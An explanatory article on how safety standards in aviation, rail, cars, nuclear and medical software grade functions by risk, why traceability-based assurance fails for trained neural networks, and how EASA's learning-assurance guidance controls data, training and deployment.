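Nuclear engineers grade a function by its role in controlling an accident. They postulate accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, and work out what has to happen to keep each one under control. Quéré and Baufreton note that the postulated accidents depend on the type of reactor and the state of the plant. Under the classification standard IEC 61226, functions with a principal role, such as shutting down the reactor, are in category A, even if they go unused for decades. Functions that support them are in category B, and those with an indirect role are in category C. The category then determines the class of the system that performs the function, from 1 (the strictest) to 3. A display that helps operators run the plant efficiently may have a low category even if it is in constant use.

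The medical software standard, IEC 62304, classifies software by the harm it could contribute to. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to harm, class B if it could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C if it could contribute to death or a serious injury. Analysts assume that the software will fail, because they have no sound way to estimate the likelihood. They can lower the class by putting a safeguard outside the software. The two-armed mammography robot described earlier would need class C software if its arms could seriously injure a patient. A lower class might be enough if a mechanical limit kept the arms' force harmless.

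The medical software classes are lettered in the opposite order from the DALs, with A requiring the least rigour rather than the most.

### Similar principles, different scales

A French group of engineers from several industries compared these schemes in *Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains* (Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues, 2012). A companion paper, *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012), sets out the common principle. Every industry starts from the effects of a possible failure, gives the function a level that reflects the risk and passes that level down to the parts that perform the function.

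The railway industry describes risk mostly by frequency, and the space industry by severity. Blanquart and colleagues consider this largely a choice of presentation. If every severity has one highest tolerable frequency, an engineer who knows one can work out the other. This seems right, but it holds only where an industry has clearly drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

In the group's later summary, Quéré and Baufreton list three differences that go beyond presentation. One is that carmakers treat exposure as a separate factor. Another is what each industry grades. Aviation grades functions and then the hardware and software items that implement them. Carmakers grade safety goals and the requirements derived from them, so a single control unit can contain requirements with different ASILs. In other industries, the software on a unit normally has one grade.

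Finally, the standards differ in the credit they give for redundancy, meaning a lower grade for parts that back each other up. ISO 26262 allows this credit at any level of the design. For instance, a carmaker could meet an ASIL D requirement with a camera channel and a radar channel that each meet ASIL B, provided its engineers demonstrate to the standard of ASIL D that the two are independent. Aviation allows the credit once, at the system level. The railway and space standards offer no specific guidance, and the nuclear standards do not consider it. The same pair of sensors could therefore receive different grades in a car and a nuclear plant.

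The detector's grades look like this under the assumptions above:

| Vehicle | Someone else is watching | Nobody else is watching | What drives the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | ASIL B | ASIL D | Whether a driver can still avoid the collision |
| Train | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | The tolerable hazard rate and how often people are on the track |
| Aircraft, taxiing | DAL C | DAL B, or A if two people could die | The number of possible deaths |

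DAL A, SIL 4 and ASIL D are each the top level of their scale, but they aren't equivalent, because their numerical targets measure different things. The 10⁻⁹ target for DAL A applies to one failure condition of an aircraft, averaged over a flight. The SIL 4 band of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ applies to the dangerous failures of one safety function. The ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ covers only random hardware failures that violate one safety goal. That figure is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and engineers often treat ASIL D as closer to SIL 3.

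The levels also require different work. Quéré and Baufreton thought that a qualitative comparison of the top levels was feasible among the standards that prescribe means, but they left open how the confidence from DAL A compares with the rest. In *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards*, Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues proposed equivalence classes, which they called tentative. The *Benchmark study on international functional safety standards*, from the French industrial safety institute INERIS, found that the standards use similar terms with different meanings, and that some of their underlying assumptions are scientifically questionable. A supplier with an ASIL D camera computer can therefore reuse much of its evidence for a train, but it cannot simply exchange its certificate for a railway one.

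### Rules for acceptable risk

Every numerical target depends on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. In railway practice, Britain, France and Germany each contributed a rule for making that decision.

The British ALARP rule requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggests that a risk to the public is intolerable, whatever the benefit, if it kills more than one in 10,000 of the people exposed to it each year. Below about one in a million a year, it considers a risk broadly acceptable. In between, an operator has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the safety it brings is worth. Suppose fitting thermal cameras to a fleet of trains would cost £3 million and prevent one death over the cameras' life, a benefit that appraisers value at £2 million. The operator would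 probably still have to fit them, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million.

The French rule is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). A new system has to be at least as safe as the existing one it resembles. A driverless train, for example, would be compared with a train that has a driver. Once the driverless train is as safe, GAMAB does not require further improvement, whereas ALARP would still require one that was cheap enough. The word "overall" means that one risk may increase if others fall by enough.

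Minimum endogenous mortality, a German rule, needs no existing system for comparison. It starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, children and teenagers between about 5 and 15, which it sets at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A new technical system must not add noticeably to that rate. The rule assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 such systems, so it allows each system a twentieth of the rate, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person a year. For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains, this limits the risk of death from the whole railway to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The obstacle detector can account for only part of that risk.

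Under the EU's common safety method for railways, a company can show that a hazard is under control by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. For explicit estimates, the method sets design targets for technical failures that lead directly to an accident. The target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if many people could die and 10⁻⁷ if only a very small number could. The train example above used half the 10⁻⁷ figure. Codes of practice for trained detectors are still immature, and a human driver is an awkward reference system because nobody designed or specified one. Companies may therefore have to use explicit estimates, although a trained model's miss rate is one of the hardest numbers to estimate.

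### Safer than a human driver

The most popular rule for automated cars resembles GAMAB and requires them to cause less harm than human drivers do. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry adopted this rule in 2017 under the name "positive risk balance". The commission held that licensing automated vehicles was justified only if they promised at least some reduction in harm, and that the remaining unavoidable risks were then acceptable. The German car industry in particular has since used this as its main criterion.

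The argument for the rule is that every death counts equally and delay leads to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so replacing every car with one that was 10 percent safer would save around 4,000 lives a year. In 2017 Kalra and Groves used this kind of reasoning to argue for deploying automated cars as soon as they were slightly better than human drivers. Some people go further and accept more deaths in the short term if that brings much safer cars sooner.

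Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that less harm is highly desirable but think that a net figure is not enough. One problem is that the figures for human drivers and automated cars may reflect different vehicles and conditions. The human statistics include driving in snow and driving drunk, in cars that are 12 years old on average. An automated car may be new, have the latest safety equipment and drive on empty streets in good weather. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so an automated car could appear several times safer than people just because of where it drives.

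They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths than the general fleet, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If the computer driver makes each car less safe than a person driving the same car would, the net figure would not show it. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of an automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than off, while the cars were still said to be much safer than the US average. The obstacle detector could provide this kind of subsidy, since its main use in cars today is emergency braking.

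Their other main objection is that a lower total can conceal who is harmed and how. In one example, road deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining death results from a car rolling through a stop sign. A human driver who did that would be negligent, and it is hard to see why driving well elsewhere should excuse a computer. A detector that missed wheelchair users more often than other people could also easily pass a test of net harm, because few people use wheelchairs.

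Besides a positive risk balance, Koopman and Widen want automated cars to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, avoid negligent driving, conform to industry safety standards, satisfy regulators about particular dangerous features and address ethical concerns. They also point out that early fleets have driven too little to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that one faulty update could cause a cluster of crashes that past averages would not predict.

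These are strong objections to using the net figure alone, but their examples are extreme, and the extra conditions can lead to more deaths overall. If a car saved 1,000 lives but caused ten additional deaths among cyclists, a strict ban on shifting risk would keep it off the road and let the 1,000 die. It might be more workable to treat such a shift as a defect that the maker must correct quickly, and to withhold approval only when the shift is large. The public may demand a bigger margin in any case. A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people could tolerate automated cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance required about a hundredfold improvement.

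### Autonomy as a second grade

Regulators have started to grade AI by how much it does without a person, in addition to the harm it could cause. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels, which apply to the taxiing detector as follows:

| Level | What the AI does | The detector on a taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts stored camera images for general statistics |
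| 1 | Supports a person's understanding or decisions | Marks a tug on the pilots' display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Applies the brakes, and the pilots can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Applies the brakes with nobody watching |

EASA wants the amount of assurance to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It also warns that having a person in the loop is not enough. A pilot who has watched an AI system brake correctly a thousand times may no longer be ready to act when it fails.

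Adelard, a safety consultancy, applies a similar idea in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (March 2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It rates risk as low for AI that only informs or advises, medium for AI with limited control and high for fully autonomous AI. These ratings are relative, so an advisory system could still be very dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision.

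Adelard then combines the consequences of a failure with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures are detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures are undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

A camera going black is a detectable failure, but a model reporting a clear path when someone is standing there is not, because its output looks exactly like a correct one. The same detector can therefore belong in both rows, and its designers have to plan for the lower row.

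The older schemes already include part of this second grade. Removing the driver changed only the controllability rating, which was enough to raise the car's detector from ASIL B to ASIL D, and removing the pilots' lookout raised the aircraft's detector from C to B. Adelard also considers whether anyone would notice the failure, which FMEA covers for individual parts but the integrity levels mostly omit. It leaves frequency out of the table because the likelihood of some AI failures, such as those on inputs unlike the training data, may be very hard to estimate and may change after retraining.

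The ratings are still much less useful than a DAL or a SIL. An engineer given a DAL can look up the objectives to meet, but a rating of "high" does not yet come with a list of required evidence. Adelard suggests that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical nuclear applications, and recommends trying assurance methods on systems with limited control at most before moving on to fully autonomous ones.

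## Assuring software by tracing it to requirements, and why trained models do not fit

For conventional software, an integrity level leads to a detailed programme of work that is much the same in outline across industries. Engineers derive safety requirements from each hazard, break these down into smaller ones and write code to meet the smallest. They then test the code against each layer of requirements, from the smallest back up. Engineers call this process the V-model because a diagram of it runs down one side of a V and up the other.

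The braking controller on the train is an ordinary hand-written program that receives reports from the obstacle detector. The hazard analysis requires it to brake early enough for the train to stop before reaching a person on the track. A high-level software requirement might be to command full braking within 0.2 seconds of a report that someone is inside the braking distance. Low-level requirements then give the formula for the braking distance and how often the program recalculates it, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly.

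The team records every link in this chain, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, or any hazard to the code and tests that address it. A line that traces to no requirement is a problem even if it works, because nobody has considered what else it might do.

### From 26 objectives to 71

In aviation, DO-178C sets out this work as a list of objectives, which gets longer as the software level rises from D to A. The totals below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools. "Independent" means that someone other than the author does the checking.

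| Level | Objectives | Of which independent | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 5 | High-level requirements, tests that cover them, control of versions and changes |
| C | 62 | 8 | Low-level requirements, reviews of the design and code, tests that run every statement |
| B | 69 | 21 | Tests that take every decision both ways, much more independent checking |
| A | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage, checks on machine code that the compiler added |

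The largest step is from level D to level C. At level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system's requirements and that the finished program meets them, but little of the work in between has to be examined. Going from B to A adds only two objectives, but the number that need independence rises by 12. Quéré and Baufreton estimate that A and B take about the same effort, far more than C, which in turn takes far more than D.

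DO-178C gives almost no reasons for its objectives. Holloway tried to supply them in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a 2013 NASA paper. He sorted the 71 objectives for level A by the part each would play in an argument that the software is correct (he counted 63 for level C, one more than Rapita). Only 21 bear directly on whether the software is correct, while 36 affect how much confidence that claim deserves and 14 provide context. Running every statement in tests belongs to the confidence group, because a program can be correct even if the tests skipped half of it, but nobody would have good grounds for believing so.

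Holloway and Graydon (2018) completed the reconstruction in *Explicate '78* and found that it depends on a large assumption. DO-178C treats correct software as safe, provided that a separate safety process has already got the system's requirements right. If programmers add a requirement during development, they have to send it to that process for analysis.

Holloway wrote in 2013 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error. That record is impressive, but "software error" excludes programs that correctly implement a bad requirement. The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely did what its designers had specified.

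### Covering the code with tests

Kirner and Kandl describe two steps in testing aviation software. Testers first write tests from the requirements until every requirement has one. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, called structural coverage, and add tests where it falls short. If some code remains unexercised, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

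The strictest measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose the train's controller brakes if the camera reports an obstacle and the radar confirms it, or if the driver presses the emergency button:

brake = (camera AND radar) OR button

This decision has three conditions, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. Under MC/DC, as Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define it, tests must show that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome. The tester therefore looks for pairs of tests in which only one condition changes and the result changes with it. Four tests are enough:

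| Test | Camera | Radar | Button | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the camera, tests 1 and 3 the radar, and tests 2 and 4 the button. According to LDRA, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

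The extra tests catch mistakes. If the programmer typed OR instead of AND, either sensor could stop the train on its own. The program would still give the right answer when both sensors report an obstacle and when neither does. Testing only those two cases would produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for level B, but only test 2 or test 3 would reveal the mistake.

MC/DC cannot detect missing code. If the programmer forgot the emergency button, the decision would have two conditions, and three tests would cover it completely. Only a test written from the requirement for a button would expose the mistake, so the requirements have to come first.

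All this is expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. DO-178C now lets companies replace some tests with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. Moy and Ledinot's *Testing or Formal Verification* reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation both found this cost-effective.

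### Six standards compared

In 2012, Machrouh and colleagues compared how much safety the lowest and highest levels provide in six standards, covering aviation, cars, railways, nuclear power, process automation and space. According to Quéré and Baufreton's later summary, all six call for more planning and stricter control of versions as the level rises, tie structural coverage to the level, and call for independent checking at the highest level. However, independent checking can mean that an outsider examines the software, whether the team followed the process, or both.

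The standards differ in what else changes with the level. In automotive software, ASIL A and ASIL D require the same documents, but ASIL D requires more formal methods to produce them. In aviation, higher levels add objectives and documents but leave the choice of method largely open. The older railway standard highly recommended formal methods for SIL 4 software, whereas DO-178C does not recommend them even at level A. Some standards concentrate on safety-related requirements, while others cover the software as a whole.

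The group's equivalence classes understandably remained tentative, with no numbers attached. A standard can require a team to review its requirements or reach a certain test coverage, and an assessor can check that it did. But these activities are only indirectly related to safety, and none of them measures how many dangerous mistakes are left. Showing that level A software is as safe as SIL 4 software would require knowing how often each fails, but software at these levels should fail too rarely for anyone to collect good statistics.

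Aircraft makers sometimes want to use components built to another industry's standard, so EASA and the FAA set up a task force in June 2019 to work out how to assess such standards.

### The "4+1" principles and the Warsaw accident

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, argue that the standards share a small core that stays constant across industries and projects. They express it as four principles, plus one that applies to the other four:

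1. **Valid requirements:** Engineers define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards.
2. **Preserved intent:** They keep the intent of those requirements as they break them down.
3. **Satisfaction:** The software meets the requirements.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** Engineers identify and deal with anything else the software might do that is dangerous.

The "+1" principle is that confidence in the other four should be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. On the Boeing 777, for example, losing the main flight computers could mean losing control of the aircraft, so their makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant, engineers could demand less of the software because there was a separate hard-wired system.

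Their example for preserved intent is an accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain. Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft had spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) and thrust reversers. Using either in the air could be catastrophic, so a high-level requirement allowed them only on the ground. The software therefore had to detect when the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified form, it released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the reversers only if the weight condition held.

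The pilots expected a crosswind, so they came in slightly fast with the aircraft banked to the right, but the wind was behind them. Only one landing gear took the weight, and its wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. With neither condition met, the software kept the spoilers and reversers from deploying, and the pilots had no way to override it. The pilot saw an embankment beyond the end of the runway and steered off to the side, but the aircraft still hit it. Two of the 70 people on board died, including the co-pilot.

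The software had met its detailed requirements, so tests based on them would have passed. The mistake was in translating "on the ground" into 12 tons and 72 knots. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the standards all require tracing between layers of requirements but are weaker on recording why a lower-level requirement is supposed to achieve the aim of the one above it. This kind of mistake can therefore go unnoticed even when the trace is complete.

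Hawkins and colleagues find the three standards they examined weaker still on other hazardous behaviour. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth suffered false warnings and dangerous autopilot movements. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But the designers had not made it keep a record of the fault through a restart. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken accelerometer. None of the three standards explicitly requires developers to look for new hazards of this kind as they design the software.

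### Requirements for a neural network

Hawkins and colleagues wrote their principles for conventional software, but the principles also help identify what changes when the software is a neural network. The need for valid requirements is almost unchanged. Engineers treat software as a black box at this stage, so it makes little difference whether someone wrote it or trained it. The calculation in the previous section allowed a detector on a driverless train to miss no more than one person in 10,000. That limit is a usable safety requirement, as long as the requirement states which people and conditions the figure covers.

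Engineers struggle to break the requirement down because they need to specify what a person looks like. They might begin with an upright shape between 0.5 and 2.2 metres tall that moves on two legs. This excludes wheelchair users, crouching children and a track worker who has collapsed, and it could include a shop mannequin. Each correction requires another exception, and even a very long list would not specify which pixels make up a leg. Engineers use machine learning here because they cannot write the rule, so what the finished model classifies as a person depends on the labelled images. Delseny and colleagues list "specifiability" among the seven main challenges of certifying machine learning.

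The A320's rule for detecting that it had landed was also incomplete, but investigators could read the rule, compare it with the conditions at Warsaw and see exactly why it had failed. If a neural network misses a collapsed track worker, it contains no rule like the 12-ton threshold for investigators to find.

More images do not replace a complete specification, because it is hard to tell what they cover. The National Academies note that camera images contain so many pixel values that every image is far from every other, and that many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. A library of 100,000 street scenes might include only 50 wheelchair users, all photographed in sunshine, and nobody would notice unless they had thought to check.

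### Weights without a trace

The parameters, or weights, also break the chain between requirements and code. DO-178C does allow for numbers stored outside the program, in a parameter data item file. Holloway and Graydon show that even at level D, developers have to verify that such a file is correct and complete. If the file holds, say, the maximum speed for each type of train, a reviewer can compare every value with a requirement.

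A network's weights would fit into such a file, but a reviewer could not check them by tracing each one to a requirement. A weight of 0.0317 may contribute to the model's outputs for people, lamp-posts and empty track, and no requirement determines its value. If engineers trained the model again from a different random starting point, they would get different weights and perhaps an equally good detector, so neither set could be called the correct one. The most they can do is trace the whole file to the whole function, which formally meets the traceability requirement but gives a reviewer nothing to check.

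### Full coverage from one photograph

Engineers can still test whether a network meets its requirements, by running it on images and counting the misses. Structural coverage, however, becomes almost worthless. In a common design, each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the total only if it is positive:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b
if total > 0, output total; otherwise, output 0

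The program repeats these few lines for every unit, and there may be millions of units. When it processes one photograph of an empty track, some totals will be positive and others negative, so it runs every line and takes its one decision both ways. That decision has only one condition, so the test also achieves full MC/DC. The testers would have reached the coverage required for level A without showing the detector a person. An untrained network with random weights would achieve the same coverage.

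Testers could instead track which units pass on a signal, but even 1,000 units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, far too many to test. The results would also be hard to interpret. When a line of ordinary code never runs, the team can look up its requirement and work out what has gone wrong, but they can't do this for a unit that never switches on, because it has no requirement.

### Hazards that nobody designed

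Finding other hazardous behaviour matters even more for a network, but engineers have fewer ways to do it. An analyst reading the Boeing 777's design could have asked what the software would remember after a restart, but reading a network's weights suggests no such questions. The National Academies reproduce a well-known example in which researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice. AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning in 2012, then classified the bus as an ostrich. Engineers can test for such mistakes and limit the harm with safeguards outside the network, but they cannot work through its design and conclude that they have found every mistake.

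The principle of proportionate confidence also still holds. For written code, moving from level B to level A adds MC/DC and a check on the compiler's output, but neither shows much about whether a network recognises people. Engineers therefore know they need more confidence but have no established way to get it. Hawkins and colleagues advise judging evidence partly by the independence, methods and tools of the people who produced it, and an assessor can still apply this to the people who labelled the images.

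Setting requirements for the whole function and matching confidence to risk both carry over well to trained models. Developers can still show that a model meets its requirements, but with weaker evidence, and the search for hazardous behaviour has to rely mostly on tests and outside safeguards. Breaking requirements down into code does not carry over at all, which is a serious loss because most of the reviews, traces and coverage measures depend on it.

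### How standards bodies responded

Some standards discouraged AI long before the current generation of models. The 2010 software part of IEC 61508 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 and above, and the old railway standard EN 50128 also advised against it. Under IEC 61508, a developer could still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. The entry concerns software that corrects faults during operation, so it is a poor guide to whether a camera may use a trained model. The National Academies report that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it.

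*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" that SAE International prepared with the European standards body EUROCAE, reviews existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems. It assesses whether those standards are compatible with a typical machine-learning project and outlines what a new standard would need. It covers ground equipment as well as aircraft.

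The National Academies found in 2025 that established safeguards against systematic failures are not generally compatible with machine learning, because it is not "specification driven". Their most important finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers need to reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. Researchers often look for one model that works almost everywhere, while safety engineers want to know the operating conditions before they start. The Academies also criticise researchers who seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. They call for new standards, regulations and testing methods, and want makers to demonstrate that a system is safe before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving others to investigate after an accident.

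The incompatibility is limited to the trained model. On the train, people still write the camera's driver software, the code that runs the network and the braking controller, and they can trace and test all three in the usual way. New guidance for machine learning in aviation and cars therefore builds on the existing software standards and adds controls on data and training.

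## Assuring trained models through their data and training

Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements, but people choose its training images, write the labels, set up the training and decide when the result is good enough. Learning assurance builds confidence in the model by controlling those decisions. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes it as planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. This work should show that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and handles inputs that were not in its training data.

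Aviation has the most detailed approach to assuring trained models through their data and training. EASA's paper covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight, and its examples include an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. The obstacle detector on a taxiing aircraft is therefore a good example for illustrating the steps.

### From a V to a W

In the V-model, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds another V for the learning, and the two side by side form a W:

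1. Engineers write the requirements for the model and define the conditions it has to handle.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They train the model and test it on data it has not seen.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again there.
5. They test the complete system against its original requirements.

Conventional parts, such as the camera's driver software, go through an ordinary V at the same time. The steps of the W repeat, because the team often has to collect more images after a bad test result. If the work produces a new requirement, such as a minimum brightness for usable images, the team has to pass it to the safety engineers. DO-178C has the same rule for requirements that programmers add.

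### What the data must contain

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the model inside it. If the aircraft may taxi in heavy snow but the model's ODD excludes heavy snow, the pilots have to manage without the detector in those conditions. The model's ODD also includes details that matter only to a camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration.

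The team uses the ODD to decide which images to collect. Separate data quality requirements cover the images' accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling and protection against corruption. EASA based these requirements on ED-76A, an existing standard for aeronautical data such as runway coordinates. The labelling rules have to be specific. If a ground worker is half hidden behind a baggage cart, for example, labellers need to know whether to draw a box around the visible half or the whole body. Otherwise they will label similar images differently, and the model will learn from inconsistent labels.

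The team then checks whether the data are complete. One method in EASA's paper divides the ODD into cells and counts the images in each. Suppose the detector's ODD has ten bands of distance, five levels of light, four levels of rain, six kinds of object and five viewing angles. The number of cells is

10 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 6,000

A library of 120,000 images would average 20 per cell, but a large share would probably show tugs in dry daylight, and some cells would be empty. Three more parameters with five values each would raise the total to 750,000 cells, so most would have to be empty.

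Checking every pair of values, such as "ground worker" with "heavy rain", is more achievable. The five parameters above have only 349 such pairs. EASA expects the final evaluation of a model to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This check would reveal that every wheelchair user in the earlier library was photographed in sunshine, as long as someone had listed wheelchair users as a category. It could still miss a gap that involves three conditions, such as wheelchair users in rain at dusk.

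Data also have to be representative, meaning that conditions appear in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can compare the brightness of the images with the brightness the camera will encounter in operation. EASA considers such tests too superficial to use alone for images, since nobody can list every possible background. MLEAP, a research project for EASA, found that engineers have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

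This check is weaker than the one a reviewer has for written code. An empty cell shows a definite gap, like a line of code that no test has run, but a filled cell shows only that the team has some images of that kind. For example, 20 pictures of tugs in the rain may all show the same tug.

### Controlling the training

The team divides its data into three sets. It trains the model on the training set, compares designs and settings on the validation set, and keeps the test set for the final evaluation.

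A test set becomes less trustworthy each time the team acts on its results. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of 1 percent, and tests them all on the same 10,000 images of people. A typical version will miss about 100. If the versions' errors are largely independent, the best-scoring version will miss only about 80 by chance, so a team that picks it will report a miss rate of 0.8 percent for a model that is no better than the others. EASA warns that going back to change a model after testing may invalidate the test set, so the team may need to build a new one.

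For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. Video needs stricter separation, because a camera that takes 30 images a second produces long runs of near-copies. If the team divides the images at random, many test images will be almost identical to training images, and the model will score well on scenes it has practically memorised. It is better to keep all the images from one airport or one day in the same set.

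Before training starts, the team documents the model's design, the learning algorithm, the starting values and the loss. It also has to explain how the loss relates to the performance that matters. A loss that treats all errors alike could produce a model that detects fewer obstacles that aren't there but misses more people, even though missing a person may be the worse error.

The team also has to choose how complex to make the model. A model that is too simple cannot learn the difference between a person and a post, while one that is too complex may learn accidental features of its training images. The team can check this by training the model several times on different samples. If the miss rates all fall between 0.9 and 1.1 percent, the process is reproducible. If they range from 0.5 to 3 percent, the best result may have been luck.

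EASA does not currently accept models that continue to learn in operation. It allows a company to start from a model that someone else has trained, as is common in computer vision. The company then has to show that the model's purpose and ODD fit the new use, and deactivate any unneeded functions. It can rely on the supplier's documentation for some of the training objectives, but has to meet those objectives itself where the documentation is inadequate. This could be difficult for a vision model trained on millions of pictures from the internet, since few suppliers keep aviation-style records.

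### Evidence about images the model has not seen

A model may do well on its training images and badly on new ones. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap:

G = | error in operation − error on the training data |

EASA requires applicants to provide a numerical bound on this gap. Such a bound is a probability statement: with probability 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than ε. One classical formula for the bound is

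ε = √( [ d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / N )

Here N is the number of training images, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a type of model can fit arbitrary data. A higher VC dimension makes the guarantee weaker.

For a large network, the formula gives almost no guarantee. A model with a VC dimension of 1 million, which is modest for a modern vision model, trained on 1 million images, has a bound of 0.83 at 95 percent confidence. If the model was wrong on 1 percent of its training images, the formula guarantees only that it will be wrong on fewer than 84 percent of new ones. Reducing the bound to one in 10,000, the miss rate allowed for the driverless train, would take about two quadrillion images. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

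Applicants can instead use the test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. With 100,000 independent test images, a standard bound of this type limits the gap between the test result and the true error rate to about 0.4 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but 0.4 points is still almost 40 times the train's limit. The bound also holds only if the test images come from the same conditions as the images in operation.

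The team then looks at how the model responds when conditions change. A stable model gives the same answer despite slight fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise. A robust one also works in adverse conditions, such as fog and snow. EASA wants tests across the whole ODD, including its edges, and with inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to fool the model.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no change below a certain size to a photograph will make the model fail to detect the person in it. However, the proof covers only that photograph and slightly altered versions of it, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

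### Checking the model on board

The model passed these tests on a training computer, but an aircraft usually carries a less powerful one. Engineers therefore remove the parts needed only for training and often compress the rest, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. Suppose the detector reports a person when its score exceeds 0.500. A distant ground worker scores 0.503 on the training computer but 0.498 after the weights are rounded, so the pilots' display no longer shows the worker.

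EASA treats any compression that could change the model's behaviour as part of the learning process, so the team has to test the compressed version too. The team then reruns the test set on the installed model, explains any differences and checks the model with the real sensors. DO-178C applies to the code that runs the model. Existing hardware guidance does not fully cover graphics processors, whose many parallel operations can interfere with one another's timing.

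Checking the installed model against the trained model is probably the most convincing part of learning assurance. Engineers have no complete specification of a person, but they can use the trained model's answer for each test image as an exact reference for the installed model.

### What aviation has approved and published

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in the EU. According to Unmanned Airspace, a drone-industry news site, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning. The public could comment until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general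 framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the proposed rules. In June 2026 it released a third issue of the concept paper for comment. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or be absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, a function's required assurance level could drop by one step if the AI made operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would be a new kind of credit, because an integrity level normally reflects only what happens when a function fails.

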